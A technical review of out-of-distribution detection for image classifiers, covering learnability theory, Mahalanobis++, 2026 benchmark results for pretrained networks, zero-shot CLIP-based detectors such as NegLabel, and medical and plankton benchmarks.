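A detector learns from ID images but must recognise kinds of images it has never seen. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses the PAC framework to study when this is possible. In that framework, a problem is learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best possible result given enough training data. The paper considers two measures, risk (the expected cost of errors) and AUROC. It concludes that there may be no algorithm that works in all scenarios, and it gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the scenarios in which learning is possible.

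The source of the difficulty under risk is easy to derive. Let $\alpha$ be the share of OOD images in use, and let $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ be a detector's error rates on ID and OOD images. Its overall error rate is

$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}.$$

ID training images contain no information about $\alpha$, the share of all images that are OOD. A detector that is close to the best for every $\alpha$ must therefore have nearly the lowest possible $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ at the same time, which is impossible when ID and OOD images overlap. Suppose that one kind of image makes up 20% of ID images and 60% of OOD images. If 1% of all images are OOD, accepting this kind causes 0.6 errors per 100 images and flagging it causes 19.8, so accepting is better. If half of all images are OOD, accepting causes 30 and flagging causes 10, so flagging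 is better.

AUROC does not depend on $\alpha$, but not knowing what the OOD images will be is still a problem. For any score fixed in advance, one can pick OOD images from wherever that score is lowest, and the AUROC will be below 50%. Some restriction on the OOD images is therefore necessary.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same amount of training data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability.

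A toy example shows how a detector can need more training data when OOD images are closer to ID images. Suppose ID images are points spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a line, and OOD images lie outside this interval, at least a distance $r$ from it. A detector that flags any point with no training point within $r$ catches every OOD image. It wrongly flags an ID image only if all $n$ training points missed the stretch of length $2r$ around it. Away from the ends of the interval, this has probability $(1-2r)^n$. Keeping this probability below 1% takes about 20 training points for $r = 0.1$, 230 for $r = 0.01$ and 2,300 for $r = 0.001$.

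For every distance $r$ there is a sufficient sample size $n$, but no single $n$ is enough for all distances, so the problem is learnable only in the non-uniform sense. Detecting OOD images takes more data the closer they are to the ID images. In $d$ dimensions the required $n$ grows like $1/r^d$, so in ten dimensions, halving the distance multiplies it by about a thousand. Real images have far more structure than this example, and networks exploit it, but the example still suggests that we should expect slower progress on near-OOD images even from good methods.

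### An unlisted dog breed

Li and colleagues make a different objection of principle. They argue that common detectors compute the answer to one question and use it for another. Bayes' rule shows what a detector would need. For an image $x$,

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}.$$

A classifier learns $P(y \mid x, \text{ID})$, the probability of each listed class given that one of them is correct, but not the probability that any of them is correct. Logit-based detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose, and feature-based detectors measure how unusual the features are.

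For a network trained on photographs of beagles, pugs, tabby cats and ambulances, a photograph of a dachshund is OOD if the classes are breeds and ID if they are broad groups such as dogs and cats. Vaze and colleagues describe a similar case with a poodle. The training photographs are the same either way, so any score that depends only on the images is also the same, and no threshold on it can be right for both class lists.

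Class labels teach the network some of the features it needs. To separate beagles from pugs, it has to learn about snouts and ears, which it could ignore if both were labelled "dog". But nothing in its training rewards a feature such as leg length, which would separate a beagle from a dachshund, a breed it wasn't trained on. It may well give the dachshund logits of 9 for beagle, 4 for pug, 1 for tabby and 0 for ambulance, a confidence of 99.3%. A blurred photograph of a real beagle might get 7 for beagle and 6.5 for pug, a confidence of about 62%, so MSP would flag the beagle as OOD and accept the dachshund.

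Something similar happens on ImageNet, where classifiers are unsure about the many photographs that contain objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the ID images, the AUROC of logit-based detectors against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

A better model of the ID images alone would not fix this. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, ID values are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD values with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID distribution flags values far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly puts the ID mean at minus infinity flags the largest values and reaches 92.1%, the best possible. The perfect model does worse because it also flags very low values, which are even less likely to be OOD than values near 0.

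Adding an "unknown" class to the training, a common remedy, works when its examples resemble the unknowns that turn up later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown, correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Bayesian methods, another common remedy, measure how uncertain the network's weights are. They became less useful as ID training data grew, because more data makes the weights more certain whatever the OOD images look like.

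These scores are indeed proxies, but proxies can work well. ASH reaches an AUROC of almost 96% on far-OOD images, where the mismatch between the two questions is exactly the same, so the mismatch alone cannot explain the gap. It matters for near-OOD images because they cause less uncertainty in the classifier and produce fewer unusual features, which leaves less signal for the scores to measure.

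### Whether better features would close the gap

If supervised training discards the features that identify unknown classes, then networks with richer features should improve near-OOD scores. Far-OOD scores should improve less, because ordinary networks can already detect some of the ways far-OOD images differ. The link between accuracy and near-OOD scores also suggests that richer features should help when they make the classifier more accurate. However, the newer torchvision weights show that a more accurate network does not necessarily have better features for near-OOD detection.

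If the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD scores comes from detectors' sensitivity to appearance, richer features might not narrow it. These features encode style and image quality as well as content, so a detector that reacts to everything unusual could improve equally on both groups. If the gap comes from tuning on far-OOD images, it should also persist, because a better network with the same tuning images would still get settings that suit textures and plants.

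According to the theoretical arguments, better features should help only partly. They increase the distance between lookalike classes, which reduces both the overlap and the amount of data a detector needs. But no feature of a dachshund photograph determines whether "dachshund" falls under one of the listed classes. A detector can get that information only from the list, for example by using the class names.

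## 2023–2026: near-OOD detection with large pretrained models

Most of the ImageNet detectors described so far ran on a ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues also ran OpenOOD v1.5 on two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-T. All three networks had trained only on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues found that the transformers had no clear advantage in detecting OOD images. They had expected one because ViT-B and Swin-T classified 81.1% and 81.6% of ID images correctly, against 76.2% for the ResNet-50.

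The ranking of the detectors did change on the transformers. ASH and ReAct, the best two on the ResNet-50, became much worse, while Relative Mahalanobis did much better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc detectors suit convolutional networks because their designers developed them on those networks. One likely reason is that a ResNet's features are never negative, whereas a transformer's can be positive or negative, so trimming large or small activations has a different effect.

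Zhang and colleagues then tried CLIP and DINOv2, two models trained on far more data than ImageNet-1K. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, so it can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. DINOv2 was trained without labels, so they used it with a linear probe, a final layer trained on top of the frozen network. Both have the same ViT-Base architecture as the ordinary classifier in the comparison.

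CLIP was substantially better than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD images, but results were mixed on near-OOD images. The DINOv2 probe was better on both groups and also more accurate on ID images. Zhang and colleagues could use only MSP and MaxLogit in this comparison, because most detectors do not work with CLIP, and they thought it was too early to draw conclusions about CLIP.

### Pretraining on ImageNet-21K

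*In or Out?*, the paper that introduced NINCO, tested 26 classifiers and found that the kind of pretraining matters a great deal. With MSP as the detector, more accurate classifiers generally had lower error rates on NINCO. Pretrained networks did better partly because they were more accurate, but they also beat other networks of similar accuracy.

When each network was paired with its best detector, detection performance was no longer linked to accuracy. The networks trained only on ImageNet-1K all did about equally well, while most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K improved much more. The clearest example was BiT, a ResNet-style network with an accuracy of only about 82%, which with ViM beat every network trained only on ImageNet-1K. The best detector for all but one network used the features directly, which suggests that pretraining on ImageNet-21K produced features that the logits do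 not fully use.

Other kinds of pretraining helped less. *In or Out?* tested an EfficientNet pretrained on 300 million images and four transformers that started from CLIP and were then fine-tuned on labelled images. These five were among the most accurate networks, but they were surprisingly poor at OOD detection. CLIP without any fine-tuning passed most of the synthetic unit tests but was not competitive with ordinary ImageNet-1K classifiers on NINCO.

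### Mahalanobis++ and the length of the features

In that study, the Mahalanobis detector gave the best result with one transformer but poor results with others of similar accuracy. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. Their main example, a SwinV2-B transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but with the Mahalanobis detector it accepted 58.2% of NINCO images as ID. A ViT-B with 84.5% accuracy accepted 31.3%.

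If feature vectors came from Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, as the detector assumes, their lengths would vary little in high dimensions. For example, the length of a vector with 1,024 independent standard normal components averages 32, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. When Müller and Hein drew features from the Gaussians that the detector had fitted to SwinV2-B, the lengths did vary little. The lengths of the real features varied much more, both within and between classes.

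They also measured how much each class's spread differs from the shared covariance. The difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3, another transformer on which this detector does badly, but only 0.05 for the ViT-B. The Mahalanobis distance appears to work well on that ViT-B because its features happen to nearly fit the formula's assumptions.

On SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors received low OOD scores whether or not they were ID. This can happen when the score depends on distance to the nearest class centre. Suppose, for example, that class A's centre is 4 units from the origin, class B's is 12 units from the origin at a right angle to A's, and the shared covariance is the same in every direction. An ID image lies 6 units to the side of B's centre, and an OOD image lies 5 units to the side of A's, on the side away from B. The OOD image gets the lower OOD score because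 5 is less than 6, even though it is 51° from the nearest class centre and the ID image is 27° from its own.

Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length 1, so that only the direction counts, and then fits the class means and the covariance as before:

$$S_{\text{Maha++}}(x) = \min_c \, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c), \qquad z = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert_2}.$$

The scaling in Mahalanobis++ lowered the departure from the shared covariance to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and 0.15 for DeiT3, and left the ViT-B at 0.05. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on the five OpenOOD sets and found that the scaling consistently improved the Mahalanobis detector. With a ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network, Mahalanobis++ mistook 18.4% of NINCO images for in-distribution ones, the lowest rate reported at the time.

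Feature length also explains some failures on the unit tests. A plain black image causes little activity in the network, so its feature vector is short and the standard Mahalanobis detector classifies it as ID. Mahalanobis++ improved detection of both these synthetic inputs and OOD classes that resemble ID classes.

### Scores in 2026

The most complete recent figures come from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who ran 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks in 2026. Their best network on most of the older test sets was EVA02-L, a transformer with 305 million parameters. It was trained first without labels, by filling in hidden parts of images, and then with the labels of ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K. The table gives its score with the best of the 21 detectors on each set. FPR@95 is the share of OOD images a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. The last column uses the samples from which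 the NINCO team removed images containing ImageNet-1K objects.

| Test set | OpenOOD v1.5 group | AUROC | FPR@95 | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | far | 99.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 98.8% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Textures | far | 94.1% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| NINCO | near | 96.7% | 16.9% | (all images checked) |
| SSB-hard | near | 92.7% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet-O | not included | 95.8% | 18.0% | 12.3% |

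Choosing the best detector separately for each set makes these results look better than they would in deployment, where no one can know in advance which detector will suit the unknown images. ViM had the lowest FPR@95 on iNaturalist and SSB-hard, and Mahalanobis++ had the lowest on the other four sets. For example, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that EVA02-L's FPR@95 on the hardest of the older sets was about 53% with Relative Mahalanobis++ fixed throughout, compared with 48.2% when they chose the detector afterwards.

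Even so, the scores are far above the ResNet-50's best listed near-OOD average of 84%. EVA02-L averages 94.7% over NINCO and SSB-hard. The next table gives the averages for all eight networks, calculated from the best detector's published AUROC on each set. It also gives $d'$, the separation between ID and OOD scores in standard deviations. The two DINO networks are linear probes on frozen features.

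| Network | Labels used in pretraining | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near $d'$ | Far $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none beyond ImageNet-1K | 82.4% | 92.3% | 1.32 | 2.02 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 89.4% | 96.7% | 1.76 | 2.61 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 90.8% | 97.2% | 1.87 | 2.70 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 91.7% | 97.3% | 1.96 | 2.72 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | ImageNet-21K | 92.7% | 97.5% | 2.06 | 2.78 |
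| EVA02-L | ImageNet-21K | 94.7% | 97.6% | 2.29 | 2.79 |
| DINOv2-g | none | 88.1% | 97.2% | 1.67 | 2.70 |
| DINOv3-7B | none | 90.8% | 97.3% | 1.87 | 2.73 |

Better networks improved near-OOD and far-OOD detection by more similar amounts than better detectors had. On the ResNet-50, replacing MSP with ASH raised $d'$ by 0.10 on near-OOD images and 0.95 on far-OOD ones. Replacing the ResNet-50 itself raised near-OOD $d'$ by 0.35 to 0.97, depending on the network, and far-OOD $d'$ by 0.59 to 0.77. Only EVA02-L gained more on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones. These gains support the idea that the ResNet-50's features, as well as the scoring rules, were limiting near-OOD detection.

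The similar pace is partly an artefact of ID images in Textures, which lower the far-OOD scores of strong networks. On the cleaned samples and the full NINCO dataset, EVA02-L has an average AUROC of 95.6% on near-OOD images and 99.0% on far-OOD images, equivalent to a $d'$ of about 2.4 and 3.3 respectively. The AUROC gap is therefore smaller than it was in 2023, but EVA02-L still separates far-OOD images from ID images much better than near-OOD images.

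Cleaning also widened the gap between the easy and hard halves of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. On the full sets, EVA02-L accepted 30.0% of the easy images and 33.1% of the hard ones, so the two looked almost equally difficult. On the cleaned samples, it accepted 7.3% and 24.0%. These samples have only 151 and 208 images, but the 17-point difference is too large to be chance.

### Unknown classes that the backbone has seen

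The main objection to these scores is that the networks may have learned to recognise the "unknown" classes before the test, as with the CIFAR result of Fort and colleagues. SSB-hard and ImageNet-O consist of photographs from ImageNet-21K, and EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21K labels, possibly with the same photographs.

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such exposure on a smaller scale in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* They compared networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K with labels to networks pretrained on the same images without labels, by methods such as MoCo v2, BYOL, iBOT and DINO. They froze each network, trained a new final layer on CIFAR-10 and used MSP as the detector. They used test photographs from 30 ImageNet-1K classes as familiar OOD images, after removing overlaps with the ID classes. The unfamiliar sets included CIFAR-100.

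| Network and pretraining | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (unfamiliar) | AUROC, ImageNet classes (familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 90.7% | 88.3% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 92.2% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 90.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| ViT-S, with labels | 92.5% | 90.7% | 98.2% |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 93.8% | 87.5% | 80.7% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 92.3% | 86.1% | 80.0% |

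Pretraining with labels gave an advantage of 2 to 5 points on the unfamiliar images but 10 to 26 points on the familiar ones. The difference was larger still with CIFAR-100 as the ID set, where the ViT-S pretrained with labels scored 89.5% on the familiar images, while iBOT and DINO scored 55.5% and 56.6%, not much better than guessing. Accuracy does not explain this, since iBOT was more accurate than the network pretrained with labels in both cases.

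Miyai and colleagues attribute the result to how the two kinds of training arrange features. Training with labels pulls images of the same class together, so a familiar unknown class forms a compact group that tends to lie outside the regions the final layer assigns to the ID classes. Without labels, images of the same class are more scattered, and some fall inside those regions. Miyai and colleagues therefore propose ignoring the final layer and measuring a test image's distance to the nearest ID training images in the pretrained features.

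This shows that exposure with labels can make a class much easier to reject. ImageNet photographs are sharper than enlarged CIFAR images, which might make them easier or harder to detect for reasons unrelated to the classes, but comparing networks on the same photographs removes most of this problem. The setting also differs from the ImageNet benchmarks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ImageNet-1K classifiers.

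The 2026 results of Rozumnyi and colleagues allow a comparison at that scale, though the tests weren't designed for this. EVA02-L and the ViT-B were trained on ImageNet-21K labels. DINOv3-7B, with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained on about 1.7 billion images without labels, and its probe was trained only on ImageNet-1K labels. If exposure to ImageNet-21K labels matters, EVA02-L and the ViT-B should have an advantage mainly on test sets taken from ImageNet-21K. The table gives AUROC with the best detector.

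| Test set | Images from ImageNet-21K | EVA02-L | ViT-B | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | yes | 92.7% | 87.8% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet-OOD | yes | 96.2% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| ImageNet-O | yes | 95.8% | 93.6% | 92.6% |
| NINCO | one class of 64 | 96.7% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| OpenImage-O | no | 98.8% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| iNaturalist | no | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Textures | no | 94.1% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
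| Places | no | 94.6% | 91.0% | 95.7% |

The results are consistent with the objection. On average, EVA02-L led DINOv3-7B by 3.7 points on the seven test sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues used from ImageNet's other classes, and by 0.2 points on the remaining six. The ViT-B, with about 87 million parameters, led DINOv3-7B by 1.5 points on the first group and trailed it by 0.8 on the second.

Most NINCO classes overlap with classes in ImageNet-21K, but nearly all NINCO photographs come from other sources, and DINOv3-7B almost matched EVA02-L on this benchmark. The advantage may therefore come less from training on the same classes than from training on the same photographs, or on others from the same collection. The separate check of the overlapping classes in *In or Out?* also supports this, but only weakly.

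Full fine-tuning is another possible explanation. EVA02-L and the ViT-B adjusted all their weights to ImageNet-1K, while DINOv3-7B stayed frozen. This might help on images that share ImageNet's style, even without any exposure to the labels. A clean test would be to pretrain the same network on ImageNet-21K with and without the test classes, then fine-tune both versions in the same way.

EVA02-L's score on SSB-hard is also suspiciously high. With 41.6% of its images ID, the set would hold a perfect detector that scored all ID images alike to an AUROC of about 79%, but EVA02-L scored 92.7%. Its FPR@95 leads to the same conclusion. If it accepts at least 24% of the clean images, the overall figure of 33.1% implies that it accepts at most about

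$$\frac{0.331 - 0.584 \times 0.24}{0.416} \approx 46\%$$

of the images with an ImageNet-1K object, against 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. In many of these the object may be small or in the background. But ImageNet-21K training could also produce this result, because it teaches a network to file a German shepherd under "police dog" when the photograph carries that label. The benchmark then rewards the network for remembering ImageNet-21K's labels.

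Exposure is unlikely to account for all of the progress. On NINCO, the best AUROC rose from 86.5% with the ResNet-50 to 96.0% with DINOv3-7B, which had no ImageNet-21K labels. DINOv3's training images probably included many of the same animals and foods, so this doesn't show that it can detect things it has never seen. That matters if the score is supposed to predict how the system will handle a new kind of object, but not for many other uses, since a classifier is better at rejecting fur seals if its backbone was trained on images of them.

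### Detecting unknown classes from the class names

Vision-language models such as CLIP can use the class names, which determine whether an image is OOD. A dachshund is OOD if the classes are other dog breeds, but not if one of the classes is "dog". The models map an image to a vector $v$ and a phrase such as "a photo of a beagle" to a vector $t$, and they are trained to make the two similar when the phrase fits the image. A zero-shot classifier compares the image with a phrase for each class and picks the closest, without training on any ID images.

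For each name, the model computes

$$a(x,t) = e^{\cos(v,\,t)/\tau},$$

where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors align and $\tau$ is a temperature, which Rozumnyi and colleagues set to 0.01. Maximum concept matching (MCM) applies a softmax over the ID class names $t_c$ and uses the highest probability, so it is MSP for a zero-shot classifier:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = -\max_c \frac{a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{j} a(x,t_j)}.$$

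Like MSP, MCM can be confident in one of the ID names when none of them is right.

NegLabel adds names that are not ID classes, called negative labels, and measures what share of the image's total similarity goes to the ID names. With $M$ negative labels $\hat t_m$,

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = -\frac{\sum_c a(x,t_c)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} a(x,\hat t_m)}.$$

An image that fits a negative label better than any ID name has a ratio near 0, and the detector flags it as OOD.

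Suppose the ID names are beagle, pug, tabby and ambulance, and the model gives a photograph of a dachshund cosine similarities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.14. Only differences matter, so the exponentials relative to "beagle" are 1, $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, $e^{-7} \approx 0.001$ and practically zero, which sum to 1.136. MCM's top probability is $1/1.136 = 88\%$. If "dachshund" is added as a negative label with a similarity of 0.31, its term is $e^{4} \approx 54.6$, and the ID names' share of the sum falls to $1.136/(1.136+54.6) \approx 2\%$.

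A photograph of a beagle might score 0.31 for "beagle", 0.26 for "pug" and 0.28 for "dachshund". The table compares the beagle and dachshund photographs using a short negative list, "sofa" and "ferret", and then the same list with "dachshund" added. The dachshund photograph's similarities to "sofa" and "ferret" are 0.19 and 0.24, and the beagle photograph's are 0.19 and 0.23.

| Photograph | MCM, top probability | NegLabel ratio, short list | NegLabel ratio, "dachshund" added |
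|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle (ID) | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| Dachshund (OOD) | 88% | 96% | 2% |

With the short list, the ratio for the dachshund is high and the detector would probably accept it, so the method depends on having a suitable word list. NegLabel draws its list from WordNet and keeps the words least similar to the ID names. This is sensible for a classifier with the class "dog", because a negative label "dachshund" would make the detector reject dogs. But if the classes are breeds, the same rule can remove the names that would let the detector reject an unknown breed.

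Other methods try to teach the model what an ID class is not. In their survey, Li and colleagues sort them by whether they use substitutes for OOD images, names or prompts for OOD classes, both, or neither. CLIPN, for example, learns a prompt that stands for "no" and trains a second text encoder to go with it. LoCoOp needs no OOD names. It uses background regions of ID photographs as substitutes for OOD images and trains the prompts so that these regions match no class. ZOC uses a text generator to propose names for each test image. Most of these methods need some training, whereas MCM and NegLabel use the pretrained model as it is.

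Rozumnyi and colleagues tested MCM and NegLabel on eight vision-language models, from two versions of CLIP to Google's SigLIP 2. They gave NegLabel 5,000 negative labels. The table shows the average FPR@95 for these eight models and for the eight supervised networks with the best of the 21 detectors on each set.

| Test set | MCM | NegLabel | Supervised networks, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
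| iNaturalist (far) | 41.8% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 44.9% | 29.6% | 12.8% |
| Textures (far) | 55.3% | 66.4% | 24.9% |
| NINCO (near) | 60.9% | 44.9% | 27.9% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 78.2% | 62.3% | 49.0% |

NegLabel cut the error rate by about 16 points on each near-OOD set and by an average of 15 points on the far-OOD sets. The far-OOD results varied widely: the error rate fell by 41 points on iNaturalist, presumably because WordNet has many plant names and few of them resemble ImageNet-1K classes, but on Textures it was 11 points higher than MCM's.

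The comparison favours the supervised networks, because their column uses the best detector for each network and set. Except on iNaturalist, where NegLabel is ahead, their lead is too large for this to be the only reason. On NINCO, the average vision-language model with NegLabel accepted 44.9% of the images, compared with 16.9% for EVA02-L and 18.1% for DINOv3-7B with their best detectors. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that CLIP might need a detector designed for it. NegLabel is such a detector and clearly improves on MCM, but zero-shot models using it still trail the best supervised ones on near-OOD images.

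## 2025–2026: tests on other domains and on ImageNet's mislabelled images

Nearly all the rankings so far come from photographs of everyday things. A hospital or marine laboratory using them to choose a detector would have to assume that the best one on ImageNet is also the best on its own images. Two benchmarks from 2025, both built on OpenOOD's code, tested that assumption.

### Medical images and plankton

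Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, assembled 14 datasets into three medical benchmarks and ran 24 post-hoc detectors on them.

| ID dataset | Classifier's task | Near-OOD images | Far-OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | sort crops of tumour tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither | tissue from other cancers, some of them in dogs | cervical and breast cells with other stains |
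| PhaKIR | name the instrument in a frame of gallbladder surgery, or say there is none | other operations, including robotic surgery on pigs | bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| OASIS-3 | tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy ones by a brain MRI scan | brains with strokes or tumours, CT scans | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |

The CT scans show the same people as the MRI scans, so the labels "healthy" and "Alzheimer's" still apply. Gutbrod and colleagues count the CT scans as near-OOD anyway, because a classifier trained on MRI is unlikely to read them reliably. They also want a detector to flag milder changes, such as a different scanner or smoke in the operating field, because medical training data is often too scarce for a classifier to cope with new equipment. OpenOOD's full-spectrum benchmarks instead require a detector to accept images with such changes.

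In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) used a public dataset of microscopic and other small sea life from Daya Bay, near Shenzhen. They divided its 92 categories into 54 ID classes, 26 near-OOD classes and 12 far-OOD classes of bubbles, body fragments and other debris. A second far-OOD group contains ordinary computer-vision datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number images. The ID classes include jellyfish, which can block a power station's cooling system. The researchers trained nine networks from scratch and tested 22 detectors.

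The table compares near-OOD AUROC for six detectors. The ImageNet-1K column repeats OpenOOD's figures for a ResNet-50.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | Tumour tissue | Surgery | Brain scans | Plankton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 94.4% |
| MaxLogit | 76.5% | 56.6% | 40.2% | 49.5% | 94.7% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 57.4% | 48.4% | 70.2% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% | 91.9% |
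| Nearest neighbour | 71.1% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 94.9% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 96.3% |

Of the six detectors, ViM and the nearest-neighbour detector are the worst two on ImageNet-1K and the best two everywhere else. ASH, OpenOOD's best post-hoc detector on ImageNet-1K, is worse than guessing on the surgery images. Gutbrod and colleagues chose each detector's settings on near-OOD images held out from the same datasets as the test images, so tuning on the wrong images cannot explain ASH's result.

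They suggest that each class forms a tighter group in the features because medical images vary less than natural ones and medical classifiers have few classes. Earlier results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, fit the explanation about few classes. The nearest-neighbour detector was also the best post-hoc detector there on near-OOD images, and ASH also did poorly. ImageNet-1K, with its thousand classes and a ResNet-50, may be the unusual case.

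The plankton scores should be discounted somewhat. Han and colleagues report each detector with the network that gave it the best test results, and ViM leads the second-best detector by only 0.9 points. They also assigned classes to the near-OOD group partly because those classes were rare or mattered less for monitoring, so the group is not made up of lookalikes the way NINCO's fur seals are. That probably helps explain why even MSP scores 94%.

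They report FPR@95 under both conventions, and the two can differ widely on real data. On near-OOD plankton images, the OpenMax detector accepted 89% of OOD images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images. When the threshold was set to flag 95% of OOD images, it flagged only 17% of ID images.

In the surgery benchmark, the classifier's average confidence when it answered "grasper" was 79% on ID frames. It also often answered "grasper" on the robotic pig surgery, where the instruments are different, and its confidence there averaged 94%. The logit-based detectors had an average AUROC of 34% on the pig surgery images, so they usually scored them as more in-distribution than the ID frames.

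Far-OOD images were not reliably easier to detect, either. On the surgery benchmark, 19 of the 24 detectors scored lower on the far-OOD group than on the near-OOD one, and ViM fell from 81% to 55%. One far-OOD set shows polyps in the bowel, and the classifier confidently labelled many of these images "no instrument". That answer is hard to call wrong, because whether the images are OOD depends on whether the class means "no instrument" or "gallbladder surgery with no instrument". The unlisted dog breed raises the same difficulty. On plankton, MSP scored 94.4% on near-OOD species, 93.5% on debris and 87.6% on the ordinary photographs and digits.

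On the medical images, the version of the Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers of the network, introduced by Lee and colleagues in 2018, averaged 96.1% on near-OOD images, against 80.7% for ViM in second place. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result is misleading. The early layers of a network respond to colours and edges, which change with the scanner and the stain. The detector separated one kind of tumour tissue almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution also differed, but did much worse on another cancer photographed with the same scanner at the same institution. It also sets the weights of its layers using labelled OOD images. The 96.1% average is useful to a hospital that wants to know when its equipment has changed, but it is little evidence that the detector can recognise an unfamiliar disease.

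### How strongly an image matches and how far the match stands out

Zero-shot detectors seem easier to apply to a new domain, because they need only a list of class names and a vision-language model such as CLIP. In July 2026, De la Jara and colleagues tested seven of them on 17 ID datasets, which include birds, food, satellite images, sketches and handwritten digits. The table shows the FPR@95 of four detectors, with ID images as positives. Unlike the others, Mahalanobis also needs some unlabelled ID images.

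| ID dataset | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 2% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| Infograph (infographics) | 100% | 87% | 81% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST (digits) | 24% | 32% | 0% | 70% |
| Mean over 16 datasets | 51% | 56% | 35% | 37% |
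| Worst of 16 datasets | 100% | 98% | 96% | 89% |

The last two rows leave out the texture dataset because its OOD images included textures from the same source. Each of the seven detectors accepted more than 80% of the OOD images on at least one dataset. Among the five detectors that need only class names, the best one changed in 7 of 13 comparisons when De la Jara and colleagues replaced CLIP with either of two newer models.

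They explain the reversals with two quantities. Let $s_c$ be the similarity between an image and the name of class $c$. The *level* is the highest similarity, and the *sharpness* is its distance from the average over all $K$ names:

$$\text{level} = \max_c s_c, \qquad \text{sharpness} = \max_c s_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_c s_c.$$

MaxLogit uses the level. MCM uses only the sharpness, since adding the same amount to every similarity leaves a softmax unchanged. In these tests MCM has a temperature $T$ much larger than the spread of the similarities, unlike the 0.01 that Rozumnyi and colleagues used. Replacing $e^{s/T}$ by $1 + s/T$ then gives

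$$\max_c \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{\text{sharpness}}{T}\right).$$

Three made-up images, each compared with four class names, show what each detector misses.

| Image | Similarities | Level | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| B | 0.22, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.30, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.0075 |

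MCM cannot distinguish A from B, and MaxLogit cannot distinguish A from C. When the class names are 200 species of bird, a photograph of a warbler resembles C because it fits many of the names about equally well. A photograph of a teapot fits none of them, so the level of the scores separates the two. This is why MaxLogit accepts only 2% of OOD images on the bird dataset, against MCM's 23%. With ImageNet's thousand names, almost any photograph matches something fairly well, but a familiar object has one name that stands out, so MCM does better there. No class name stands out for satellite tiles, and MCM is almost useless on them.

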